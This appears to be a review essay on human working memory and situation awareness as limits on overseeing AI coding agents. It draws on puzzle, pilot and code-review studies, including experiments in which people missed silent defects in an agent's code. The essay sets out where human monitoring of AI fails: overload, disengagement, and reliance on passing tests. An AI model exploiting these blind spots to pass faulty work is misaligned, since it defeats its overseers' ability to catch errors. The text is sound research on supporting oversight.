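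Deduction is hard for people, though it takes the simulated players no effort. In *The psychological puzzle of Sudoku*, Lee, Goodwin and Johnson-Laird (2008) gave 18 students who had never played the game up to four minutes to work out a single digit. On one type of problem, the students averaged 122 seconds when the answer depended on two rows, columns or boxes, and about 170 seconds when it depended on four.

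The simulation rates puzzles with more empty cells as harder, but Lee and colleagues show three puzzles with the same number of empty cells that range from mild to fiendish. They attribute difficulty mainly to how many digits a player can deduce at each stage, which averaged 4.3 for easy puzzles and 1.3 for fiendish ones. The simulation also scores everyone against the worst player, so a good score on a hard puzzle doesn't mean the player came close to finishing it.

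Leu and colleagues deliberately excluded note-taking because notes extend a player's memory. But Lee and colleagues argue that people can't solve hard puzzles until they start recording which digits each cell could hold. They randomly divided 20 students into two groups and gave both groups three kinds of problem. Students who saw the possible digits printed in the cells solved 85%, 75% and 50% of the problems, compared with 70%, 30% and 25% for students who didn't. The printed digits saved students from working out the possibilities as well as from remembering them, so the lighter memory load can't explain the whole difference.

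### Minesweeper with and without earlier answers

In Minesweeper, players work out which squares of a grid hide mines from numbers showing how many mines are in the neighbouring squares. For their first experiment, Cheyette and colleagues recruited 114 people and excluded 11 for poor accuracy or implausibly fast answers. Each person played 12 boards, with most squares already open and 12 to 19 still closed. The program highlighted one square, the player decided whether it hid a mine, and the program revealed the correct answer before moving to another square.

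These answers stayed on the board for one group and disappeared for the other. Both groups were about equally accurate at first, but people who couldn't see the earlier answers got worse as the game went on. Everyone had been shown every answer, so the decline seems to come from limited memory rather than from failing to look.

Everyone played half of the boards with the squares in an order that required little memory at each step, and half with the squares in an order that required more. The harder order lowered accuracy at the start. People improved later if the earlier answers stayed visible.

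So people reason less accurately when they have to remember their earlier results. The experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself made them forget, because no group waited as long without reasoning.

In the second experiment, 55 people played the same boards in whatever order they liked, but could see the numbers only through a three-by-three window that they moved with the mouse. They averaged 92% accuracy and took 141 seconds per board. Cheyette and colleagues then fitted a computer model to their play. The model considers a few squares at a time and keeps a list of the mine layouts that are still possible. It has a limited memory for this list, measured in bits:

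**bits = log₂ (number of ways to choose the remaining layouts from all possible layouts)**

Four squares have 16 possible mine layouts. If exactly one square hides a mine, four of those layouts remain. There are 1,820 ways to choose four layouts from 16, or 10.8 bits. With five squares and one mine, the figure is 17.6 bits.

The limit that best fitted people's play was 13.8 bits, enough for the first list but not the second. For the second, the model would drop layouts at random until only about three of the five were left. Two squares could then appear certainly safe when either might hide the mine. A developer who forgets that customers can return two things on different days could make the same kind of mistake and conclude that a second refund is always an error.

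The model also estimates how much it is forgetting, and tends to abandon a line of reasoning that is getting too big for its memory. Cheyette and colleagues tested simpler versions of the model on held-out data. Measured in log likelihood, removing the memory limit worsened the fit about three times as much as removing the model's estimate of its forgetting, and about 13 times as much as removing the penalty for taking time. People therefore seem to have limited memory and to choose problems that fit within it.

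The 13.8-bit figure depends on how the model represents a board and can't be converted into a number of agents or lines of code. The model also predicted how soon people first marked each square correctly (correlation 0.75) better than how long they spent considering it (correlation 0.54).

The model also does not keep a separate representation of other work that close reasoning could push out. If anything, it suggests the reverse, that switching to other work could disrupt close reasoning. The model clears its memory when it starts a new problem, and a developer who interrupts a review to look at another agent may likewise have to rebuild some half-finished reasoning.

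### Seven differences between a puzzle and oversight

Overseeing AI differs from these puzzles in ways that could weaken or strengthen the competition between scanning and checking. The differences listed below are inferences, and some affect memory and time in opposite ways.

| In oversight | Competition for memory | Competition for time |
|---|---|---|
| Records stay available | Weaker | Stronger, because looking things up takes time |
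| The situation changes during a check | Stronger | Stronger |
| There is no single agreed solution | Stronger | Usually stronger |
| Faults are rare and plausible | Stronger during a check, but forgetting is more often harmless | Stronger |
| Overseers bring expertise | Weaker | Mixed, because experts also get more output to check |
| Overseers choose how deep to go | Weaker | Weaker |
| Others can share the work | Weaker, except where people must pass on what they know | Weaker, except for the time spent passing it on |

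### Records that stay and situations that change

The developer is usually in the same position as the Minesweeper players whose earlier answers stayed on the board. The test agent's question is still in its window after the refund review, so a developer who forgets it can look it up, though the search can be slow. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's trace is long, dense and scattered across components that can change or disappear. They add that even a simple question, such as why the agent chose a particular tool, can be impossible to answer in practice. Also, a display that helps puzzle players may not help people who review AI output.

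A Sudoku grid stays the same while the player thinks, but AI agents keep working while their overseer thinks. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes.

At the median pace, any other agent still working when the developer starts a twenty-minute review would stop within about a minute and then wait. The developer's picture of its work would be out of date but would get no worse after that, and the main loss would be idle time. An agent that works throughout the review is a bigger problem. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), one prompt sets off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100.

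Change also affects which memories are worth keeping. When a simulated Sudoku player's memory overflowed, it lost findings that were still true. In oversight, the oldest facts are often the most likely to be wrong. The developer may come to no harm by forgetting that the filter agent was editing the order page, but could be misled by remembering it if the agent has since moved on to the date code that invoices also use.

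The developer therefore has to replace facts as well as retain them, and has to do some of this during the review. Langerock and colleagues' results suggest that this is when a fast pace is most likely to harm memory.

### Several right answers and few obvious mistakes

A proper Sudoku has one solution, and so did every board that Cheyette and colleagues used. AI systems often produce code or long texts that, as Mitchell and colleagues note, have no single correct answer. This makes reviewing harder for people who, like those Wurzel Gonçalves observed, compare code with the solution they expected.

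Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, show how often such expectations could fail. They gave puzzles with three to eight correct answers to 521 people, and gave each puzzle a hundred times to three AI models. They measured how varied the correct answers were, on a scale from 0 (always the same answer) to 1 (an even spread). People averaged 0.82, and the models averaged between 0.29 and 0.48. On Sudoku puzzles that asked for any one legal digit, people scored 0.91 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.02.

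If people choose evenly among five correct answers, a reviewer will have the AI's answer in mind only one time in five. The other four times, the reviewer has to understand an unfamiliar solution and decide whether its differences from their own matter, perhaps while still holding their own in memory. In the shop, one developer might expect the code to record each return, and another might expect it to look up what the payment service has already paid. Either could work. The agent's version records each order instead, which is wrong, but a reviewer can't tell that just from seeing that it differs from what they expected.

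These puzzles were simple, and people had to solve them instead of checking someone else's solution. A check can also be shorter when a problem has several right answers, since a reviewer may accept the first workable solution without looking for the best one.

Mistakes in a puzzle are also easier to learn from. Each Minesweeper board had ten mines among its 12 to 19 unsolved squares, so people had good reason to expect them, and in the first experiment they found out immediately whether they were right. Overseers may check many good outputs before they find a fault, and they may never hear about the faults they miss. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that around 10% of an agent's explanations were confidently wrong.

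When faults are rare, most memory lapses do no harm. But a plausible fault takes more effort to find and may show up only when someone compares the output with outside facts, such as the shop's rule about refunds. People may also spend their effort on the wrong checks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, a fault that passes the available automatic checks. A person with plenty of memory to spare can miss such a fault because they don't realize what evidence they need.

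People in the Minesweeper experiments seemed to know roughly how much they could handle. But an overseer who rarely finds out about missed faults has little chance to learn when a review has become too much to keep in mind.

### What overseers know and what they leave out

Lee and colleagues gave ten newcomers to Sudoku 15 minutes with each of three puzzles. The newcomers placed only about two correct digits per puzzle, while an experienced player could finish an easy puzzle in that time. But the newcomers were already discovering tactics and could explain them in writing. A familiar tactic, like a familiar chunk of code, takes up less working memory than a new one.

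Expertise is often narrower than a job title suggests. In its study of expertise, Anthropic rated people separately on each task, because a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner at Rust. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who had released a feature written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and said the code "looked legit".

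Experts also end up with more to check. In about 400,000 sessions that Anthropic analysed, a typical prompt in an expert's session led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words in a novice's. Claude itself rated people's expertise from the transcripts. Experts' sessions succeeded more often, so the extra output was not necessarily worse, but someone still had to decide whether to read it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people lose skills they leave to automated systems. If so, an overseer's advantage could shrink over time.

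People also have a freedom that the simulated Sudoku players lacked. A simulated player with too little room for skills couldn't take any from its store, even when it kept losing. People can decide how much detail to keep in mind. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, describe this as a balance:

**value of a mental picture = how well a plan based on it works − number of details it includes**

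In one experiment, 161 people found their way through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the researchers' model predicted would be worth including. In a later experiment with 78 people, the same model predicted which obstacles people would remember, including some that were far from the best route but important for choosing it.

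An overseer who can't recall something about an agent may therefore have judged it unimportant from the start. This makes it harder to measure how much a review causes people to forget. A fair test would cover facts the overseer had a reason to remember, such as the test agent's question, and not whether the order page saves the chosen dates.

The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues reviewed work more thoroughly when the stakes were higher. They examined changes to large existing systems closely, but one was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. To save effort, some judged the agent's plan instead of its code, relied on test results, or skimmed. The researchers call this good-enough supervision and see it as a necessary adaptation rather than laziness.

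People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of checking every step. This may often be reasonable, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API were irreversible. Still, even a reversible mistake can do harm until somebody notices it.

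Choosing what to ignore was easier in the mazes, where people could see every obstacle first, than it is for an overseer, who doesn't know where the fault is. A developer who accepts the refund change because its tests pass saves working memory and time but misses the fault, so the customer who returned the shoes and the coat still doesn't get the second refund.

### Sharing the work

The simulated Sudoku players copied each other's skill weights, but each worked on the grid alone. A developer, by contrast, could ask a colleague to look after the filter agent during the refund review, or have a second AI system check the refund agent's code. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organizations train overseers to recognize fatigue and rotate them to protect their attention.

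One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when their reports agreed. But in Wang and colleagues' study, the AI models' choices of answer resembled each other much more than they resembled people's. That comparison covered only correct answers, so it doesn't show that models make the same mistakes. Still, if models reach their answers in similar ways, agreement between two models may be weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a person.

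A colleague brings a second working memory, but the two people have to tell each other what they know. Suppose one reviews the refund change while the other looks after the test agent. Each has less to remember, but when the test agent asks whether a second refund on the same order counts as an error, the reviewer may not hear the question, and the colleague may not know that the answer is already in the new code.

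## Whether keeping track of a situation depends on working memory

Pilots, drivers and air traffic controllers have to keep up with a situation that keeps changing while they deal with one part of it, so they are closer to an overseer than puzzle players are. Several researchers have tested whether people with a larger memory span are more aware of what is going on around them. The results depend a good deal on how the researchers tested awareness and how experienced the people were.

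### Endsley's model and its critics

In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Endsley named attention and working memory as critical limits on how well people take in and interpret a changing situation. In *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting* (2026), Huang, Guo and colleagues describe how pilots use working memory at each of her three levels of situation awareness: to hold on to what they have just perceived, to combine separate cues with what they already know, and to imagine what will happen next.

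In a 2015 review of criticisms of her model, Endsley argued that experienced people rely heavily on long-term memory for situation awareness, especially on mental models, their lasting knowledge of how a system works. Some critics had taken her to mean that situation awareness is held entirely in working memory, but three to five chunks would be too few to fly an airliner. Endsley argued that the criticisms rest on misunderstandings. Her 1995 paper had already treated mental models and clear goals as ways around the limits of working memory.

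How much a particular person's awareness of a situation depends on working memory remains an open question. Working memory should matter most for newcomers, who have no mental model to rely on.

Working memory may also matter more for some facts than for others. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, supports Endsley and relates the division between long-term and working memory to how fast the situation changes. The developer has time to learn the three agents' goals, which stay the same all afternoon, but there is little point in learning their current steps, which may change every minute. If they therefore rely on working memory for the steps, a close review should make the developer lose track of the steps sooner than the goals, though no study of AI oversight has tested this inference.

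### Long-term working memory

Most people can't use long-term memory to hold information they are working with, because retrieving a particular item is too slow and unreliable. In 1995, Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that skilled people can, and called this ability long-term working memory. In their account, a skilled person quickly stores new information in long-term memory and keeps only a few cues in working memory, each of which lets them retrieve much more.

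The idea grew out of research on people who had trained themselves to remember long strings of digits. Delaney (2018) explains that they attached the digits to a retrieval structure, a set of cues they knew they could reproduce later. To recall the digits, they rebuilt the structure and combined its cues with meaningful associations and a sense of what was recent. Long-term memory was unreliable only when people lacked cues that picked out the memory they wanted.

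The developer could use "filter", "refund" and "test" as cues, each for recalling one agent's goal, step, question and reach. The details would drop out of working memory during the review, but thinking of the test agent would bring back its question. This goes further than chunking because the developer could store a new fact, such as this agent's 30-second wait, as well as recognize a familiar pattern.

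The skill is narrow because people build it around what they expect to need later in a particular kind of work. Years of reviewing code may therefore do little for someone's memory of what several agents are doing. Similar memories can also interfere with each other. If the test agent asks a question, gets an answer, and later stops with another question, the same cue now leads to both questions. Ericsson and Kintsch thought that experts learn to deal with this, but critics argue that evidence from chess limits how widely their theory applies.

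Sohn and Doane (2004), in *Memory Processes of Flight Situation Awareness*, measured pilots' ordinary working-memory capacity and long-term working memory skill, using spatial and verbal material, and compared the results with performance on tasks that required situation awareness. The best predictor of performance was spatial working-memory capacity among novices and, among experts, skill at remembering meaningful combinations of the aircraft's attitude (its tilt) and engine power.

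We would expect this from Endsley's account. The account also suggests that a new overseer has more to lose from a close review than one with experience overseeing this kind of system.

### Pilots' memory spans and what they know

The most detailed of these studies is Çak's *Effects of Working Memory, Attention, and Expertise on Pilots’ Situation Awareness* (2011). In it, 36 pilots flew a demanding route in a simulator and had to turn back when the weather worsened. The simulation froze twice, and the pilots turned away from the instruments to answer 13 written questions in all from memory. They also answered questions while flying, with the instruments in view, and Çak timed their correct answers.

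After about an hour's rest, the pilots took three tests. One was a complex span task. Another measured how much they slowed down when naming the colour of a word that spelled a different colour, which requires holding back the habit of reading it. The third measured how much they slowed down in making simple choices when they also had to listen to a weather broadcast in one ear and ignore cockpit talk in the other.

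| Measure | Correlation with correct answers from memory | Correlation with time to answer, instruments in view |
|---|---|---|
| Working-memory span | 0.74 | −0.34 |
| Hours flown in this type of simulator | 0.46 | −0.59 |
| Slowing caused by listening | −0.33 | 0.56 |
| Slowing caused by mismatched colour words | 0.14 | 0.28 |

In the right-hand column, a negative number means that pilots with a higher score answered faster. When Çak considered all four measures together, span and simulator hours predicted how much pilots could answer from memory. Simulator hours and the two attention measures predicted how fast they answered with the instruments in view, and span no longer improved that prediction. Cak and colleagues (2020) report the same pattern in a journal article of the same title.

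A correlation of 0.74 is very high for this kind of research. Differences in span could account for about 55% (0.74 squared) of the variation in the pilots' answers from memory. With only 36 pilots, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.86.

The correlation may also have another explanation, because answering questions about hidden instruments is itself a memory test. People with good memories ought to do well at it even if they are no better at following a flight. Çak replies that two measures can have something in common without being the same. That is true, but the correlation could still reflect the test more than the skill of following a flight.

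Two other studies add to this worry. Çak describes a 2007 experiment in which Gonzalez and Wimisberg had 36 volunteers schedule work in a simulated water purification plant. Scores on a visual span test predicted the volunteers' awareness of the situation only when they answered questions with the display hidden. Çak also describes a study by Durso and colleagues (2006) that predicted performance on an air traffic control task from measures of ability, personality and background, including two working-memory tests. Adding people's answers from memory about the traffic improved the prediction by only 2%.

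The column of the table that applies to an overseer depends on what is on the screen. If all the agents' rows stay in view, the developer mostly needs to divide attention well and know where to look. If the refund code fills the screen for twenty minutes, the developer is more like a pilot who has turned away from the instruments. Research for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, put air traffic control instructors in both situations. They answered some questions with the traffic display removed and others by a method that did not rely on memory.

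*Individual differences in working memory affect situation awareness* (Gutzwiller, 2011) provides the best reason to think that the link is more than an effect of the test. Gutzwiller and Benjamin Clegg gave 99 novices three working-memory tests and combined the results into one score. They measured awareness during a simulated firefighting task, in ways that didn't rely on memory. Working memory did not predict how well people perceived what was happening, but it did predict how well they dealt with upcoming events. This matters for oversight because a status screen helps least with looking ahead.

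The link between working memory and situation awareness doesn't appear in every group. *Exploring the Effects of Working Memory Capacity, Attention, and Expertise* (Özcan, Çakır and Say, 2013) compared professional pilots with people who fly simulators. The two groups had similar cognitive abilities, but the simulator pilots' awareness was related to expertise and to holding back habitual responses, not to working memory. Özcan and colleagues suspect that the simulator pilots had practised too unsystematically, but they would need another study to confirm this.

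Huang and colleagues combined 31 studies of pilots and got a lower estimate than Çak's. Working-memory test scores had an average correlation of about 0.40 with flight performance, which corresponds to about 16% of the variation in performance. Tests of perception and of multitasking predicted performance just as well. Working memory may be more closely related to awareness and decisions than to handling the aircraft, but the evidence for this fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.0503), and allowing for such differences didn't improve the overall model.

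Çak also studied scanning by tracking the eyes of ten expert pilots as they watched videos of flight instruments. In one task they had to spot instruments with wrong or conflicting readings. The more experienced pilots looked at each instrument for less time. Span had no detectable effect on how long or how often they looked, but a comparison of two groups drawn from only ten people could detect only a very large difference.

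### Cyclists who only had to watch

A study of cyclists shows how easily something else can produce a link between span and awareness. Lehtonen, Airaksinen and colleagues (2017), in *Game-based situation awareness training for child and adult cyclists*, showed 36 children aged 9 or 10 and 22 adults 30 short videos filmed from a bicycle. Each video stopped without warning and disappeared. The players then chose which of two or three marked places had contained a road user who might cross their path, or something that could hide one.

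| | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 72% | 83% |
| Items recalled in a span test | 30% | 76% |

Across all the players, span accounted for 34% of the variation in accuracy. Age group (child or adult) accounted for 43%, and adding span didn't improve the prediction. Within either group, span didn't predict accuracy. Adults have bigger spans than children, but they also have more experience of traffic and better control of their attention, and either could explain their better scores.

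The players only had to watch. Lehtonen and colleagues cite earlier research in which adults with low working-memory spans were worse at noticing hazards only when they had a second task, such as steering. Likewise, a developer with a modest span may follow three agents well until they also have to start a review.

### Differences between people and losses within one person

Most of these studies compare people with each other. An employer could use such a correlation when choosing overseers, but it can't show whether reviewing code makes any of them lose track. Imagine three developers who follow the same three agents:

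| Developer's span | Facts known before a review | Known afterwards if the review costs nothing | Known afterwards if the review costs everyone three facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 7 |

Span and awareness are perfectly correlated in every column, whether or not the review does any harm, so the correlation is not evidence of harm. A lack of correlation would not rule out harm either. Three developers with identical spans could each lose three facts, and no correlation would appear because their spans don't differ.

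Showing a trade-off requires an experiment that changes the load on working memory. *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes one by Johannsdottir and Herdman, who gave people with at least two years' driving experience extra memory tasks during a simulated drive. Some tasks were visual and spatial, and others were verbal. Drivers understood the traffic around them less well when given the extra tasks.

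This experiment is closer to the overseer's problem than any correlation, because the experimenters imposed the load. It also shows that a couple of years' experience doesn't protect people from the load's effects. But the drivers' extra task was to remember things, whereas a reviewer mainly has to reason. An extra task can also take people's attention off the road, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from a shortage of memory and how much from having less time to look.

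Zhou and colleagues tested whether training working memory improves awareness, as it should if limited working memory holds awareness back. They randomly divided 38 young people from the Chinese air force into a training group of 20 and a control group of 18. The training group saw squares appear on a grid while hearing numbers, and had to respond whenever the square or the number matched the one a set number of steps earlier. They trained for 40 minutes a day, six days a week, for two weeks, and the task got harder as they improved.

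Before and after the training, the training and control groups flew a simulated mission that stopped six times for questions. They answered 38 questions in all, without seeing the instruments. Only the training group's scores rose.

Several things besides better awareness could explain that result. The questions relied on memory, so the training may have helped people remember the answers without helping them follow the flight. The training group also improved on a test of abstract reasoning, so the benefit may not have come from working memory specifically. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that other studies have failed to carry over the benefits of such training, perhaps because they had too few people or too little training. It would be premature to give overseers memory training. Teaching them about the system they oversee has better support, given how much expertise mattered in the pilot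 studies.

### Losing track with too little to do

People can also lose track of a situation when they have little to remember or work out. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, describes the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who monitor an automated system lose awareness of what it is doing and struggle to step in when it fails. She attributes this to poor displays, complacency, lapses of vigilance, and a loss of mental engagement with the task.

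In February 2009, a faulty altimeter on a Turkish Airlines flight led the automatic throttle to cut the engines' thrust too early. The Dutch Safety Board, which Çak quotes, found that the crew failed to monitor the aircraft's speed and pitch as it slowed. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing nine people. The crew were overseeing a system that had taken over part of their job, and they missed what it was doing. Landing is a busy time, so this wasn't a case of boredom, and the crash had causes well beyond the crew.

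Endsley calls the general pattern the automation conundrum. The more of a job a system automates, and the more reliably it works, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to and be able to take over. She counts a system as more automated if it covers more functions, runs for longer, handles longer sequences of tasks, or leaves less of the work to people. An agent that can work for an hour is more automated in this sense than an earlier one that stopped every few minutes.

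Despite the conundrum, a more reliable agent can still let fewer faults through. Suppose an agent makes 10 faults in every 100 changes and its overseer catches 80% of them, so 2 get through. A better agent makes only 2 faults, but its overseer, now less alert, catches just 30% of them, so 1.4 get through on average. However, each fault the better agent makes is much more likely to be missed (70% rather than 20%), and some may be serious. Endsley cites a similar idea from Wickens, the lumberjack effect, in which automation improves routine performance but can make the outcome worse when something unusual happens.

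People who realize they have lost track usually slow down and look for more information, but often they don't realize it. Endsley's review of 37 studies found that people's ratings of their own awareness corresponded very poorly to objective measures. In a survey of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46% believed the car's autopilot improved their awareness, yet 45% reported more complacency and 15% reported letting their minds wander or driving while tired. Endsley suggests that an autopilot makes awareness more variable because it gives drivers more chance to look around but also more chance to drift off.

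The cyclists who only had to watch did well, but their videos lasted about 11 seconds on average and they knew a question was coming. An overseer may watch a reliable agent for hours before anything goes wrong.

AI could also weaken the main protection that experienced people have. Endsley notes that machine-learning systems are hard to understand from the outside and can change over time, so users may not notice that their mental model is out of date. If experience lets people get around the limits of working memory by giving them good mental models, a change in the agents could leave even an experienced overseer depending on working memory again. This is an inference from Endsley's two arguments, and none of these studies tested it.

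People can't realistically follow each step of some AI systems. The National Academies describe "on-the-loop" oversight of AI that works too fast, or on too much data, for people to step in before an error happens, though they may still be able to switch the system off or change how it behaves. These overseers need to know whether the system as a whole is working properly, which takes a different sort of awareness from remembering each agent's progress.

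If disengagement is the problem, a close check may help. After an hour of looking at three rows marked "working", the developer may know very little about any of the agents. Reading the refund change would make them think about what the code does. This would probably improve their awareness of the refund agent and perhaps of the test agent, whose question is about the same rule, but not of the filter agent.

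A review could therefore make an overloaded developer lose track of the agents, but help a disengaged developer catch up with at least one agent. Taking an agent away should help the overloaded developer but could make matters worse for the disengaged one.

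## Checking one AI output in depth

A developer can read every line of the refund change and still miss its fault, because no single line looks wrong. To find the fault, the developer has to know what the change should do, work out what it does, and think of a case where the two differ. Research on reviewers supports each of the five steps below, though no single study sets out all five.

| Step | In the refund change | What the developer has to hold in mind |
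|---|---|---|
| Recover the requirements | The shop should pay once for each return, even if the payment service is slow | The rule and the situations it covers |
| Form an expectation | The code should record which returns the shop has paid for | The rule and the expected design |
| Trace the code | Follow Monday's shoes and Friday's coat through it | The expected design, the current line, and what the code has recorded so far |
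| Produce evidence | Run a test with two returns from one order | The suspected fault, the details of the test and the right result |
| Interpret the evidence | Decide whether the code was right to block the second refund | The right result and the reason for it |

### From requirements to evidence

Experienced reviewers usually gather context before they look at the code. They did so in 23 of the 25 reviews that Wurzel Gonçalves observed, most often from the description of the change. In one review out of five, they also had to look at other changes. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) also describes a period of orientation, followed by repeated decisions as the reviewer reads. In the shop, the typed instruction covers only half of the requirement, since nobody wrote down that every return is owed a refund.

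Some of the reviewers had agreed on a solution with the code's author in advance. They found reviewing easier because they mostly had to check whether the code matched it. A developer who has approved an agent's plan may have the same advantage, as long as the plan was right.

Tracing means working out by hand what code would do with particular values. In *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, which predates coding agents, Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021) studied how much people can remember while tracing. In one experiment, 15 people saw ten pairs such as "x = 4" for two seconds each and then recalled about seven. In another, 14 people worked through a program one line at a time, adding and subtracting earlier values without being able to look back. How far they got suggests they could hold about six. The difference between the two results was not statistically significant,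 which seems to conflict with the large losses in the letter experiments. But the two experiments used different people and different ways of measuring memory, so the comparison could easily have missed a real loss.

Of the 101 errors people made while tracing code, 53 could have come from using the value of the wrong variable. Someone tracing the refund code could similarly confuse an order number with a return number, and would then see nothing wrong with the code.

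People also change how they read when there is more to trace. The reviewers whom Wurzel Gonçalves observed mostly read small changes from top to bottom. With larger changes, they often started with the easy parts or the core, or divided the changes into pieces. One who reviewed only part of a change said it was "impossible to fit [it] into my head". Reading a change in pieces makes it harder to see how the pieces fit together, so in two reviews the reviewer finished by reading the whole change in order.

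A test can expose a fault only if correct code and faulty code would give different results:

| Test | Refunds from correct code | Refunds from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| One return, and the payment service answers at once | 1 | 1 |
| One return, and the payment service answers late | 1 | 1 |
| Two returns from two different orders | 2 | 2 |
| Two returns from the same order | 2 | 1 |

The developer could run the first three tests repeatedly without finding the fault. Even the last test needs interpreting. A message like "refund blocked: order already refunded" may look like a success to someone thinking about double payments. Writing down the expected number of refunds before running the test should make that mistake less likely.

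### Thirty-six people and a faulty coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026, Dinithi Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people do this. They recruited people aged 19 to 35 who knew at least basic Python, and analysed results from 36 of them. Each person did six tasks in which a coding agent wrote a single function. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two, and visibly failed the automatic checks in the other two. The order varied between people.

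Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, ask the agent questions and reopen the task's requirements at any time. The code had to pass the automatic checks before they could submit it, but the experimenters told them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with silent defects. People resolved 28 of them, or 39%. The rate varied enormously with the defect:

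| What the function should do | Silent defect | Resolved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up each member's charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 6.1 minutes |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 10.1 minutes |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 minutes |
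| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 minutes |
| List who attended each class | Lists each member only once, even if they went to several classes | 3 of 12 | 7.3 minutes |
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The attendance defect closely resembles the refund fault. The attendance code keeps one record per member when it needs one per member per class, just as the refund agent keeps one record per order when it needs one per return. Three-quarters of the people who faced the attendance defect handed in the faulty code.

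People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Anyone who found a defect also needed time to fix it, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have been enough to resolve the missed tasks. People also spent longer on the back-to-back classes than on the refunds, but were far less likely to find the defect.

Confidence was a poor guide to whether someone had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), people rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on average, on the one they resolved. But finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough, so an employer shouldn't rely too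 much on this rating either.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An employer choosing someone to check an agent's code should therefore probably give more weight to programming skill than to experience with agents.

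A visible failure may make people check the next task more carefully. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. Overall, people did about equally well on silent defects before and after they had seen a visible failure.

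### Where the checks broke down

Nearly everyone did some checking beyond what the experiment required. Dissanayake and colleagues used people's messages to the agent, test inputs and edits to work out how far each check got.

| How far the check got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic checks | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Checked a relevant risk, but not one that would reveal the defect | 5 |
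| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after producing evidence of it | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

In 34 of the 43 misses, people never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. When people did produce such evidence, they fixed the defect in 26 of 35 cases. So the hardest part seems to be thinking of the right test. But the people who thought of it may also have been better programmers, so giving everyone the right test might not bring them all to that success rate.

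The right test for the function that added up charges was an approved charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. A test with a cancelled charge would be relevant to the requirements but miss the defect. Asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for was no more specific than rerunning the example. One participant assumed that the code was correct because the tests and automatic checks had passed, as did some developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed.

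People may not look for a counterexample until they suspect a fault. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge AI-written assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. When they accepted a faulty assertion, they were about as confident as they were in their other answers.

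They took an average of 123 seconds when they caught a faulty assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. In a follow-up, ten people explained their thinking aloud. They worked through a counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong, but in 14 of those 18 they did so to confirm a suspicion they already had. Reviewers who don't already suspect a faulty assertion may therefore never work through a counterexample that would show it is wrong.

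Explanations written by AI didn't make the programmers more accurate overall. Explanations that left out part of what an assertion required made them more confident than no explanation did. Unlike Dissanayake and colleagues, the researchers found no sign that more experienced programmers did better. This may be because judging a short assertion requires a narrower skill than checking and repairing a function.

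### What limited memory could explain

Dissanayake and colleagues gave people one task at a time, with no other agents to keep track of, so their experiment can't show that checking makes people lose track of other work. It also can't show that people missed defects because they ran out of working memory, since they could always open the requirements with one click and the researchers didn't measure working memory.

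Memory could still have contributed. Someone might read that members can attend several classes, then forget it while working out how the code removes duplicates. Their log would look the same as if they had never realized the requirement mattered. Memory lapses might also explain some of the five cases in which people produced evidence of a defect but didn't recognize it, since they had to compare the output with the result they expected.

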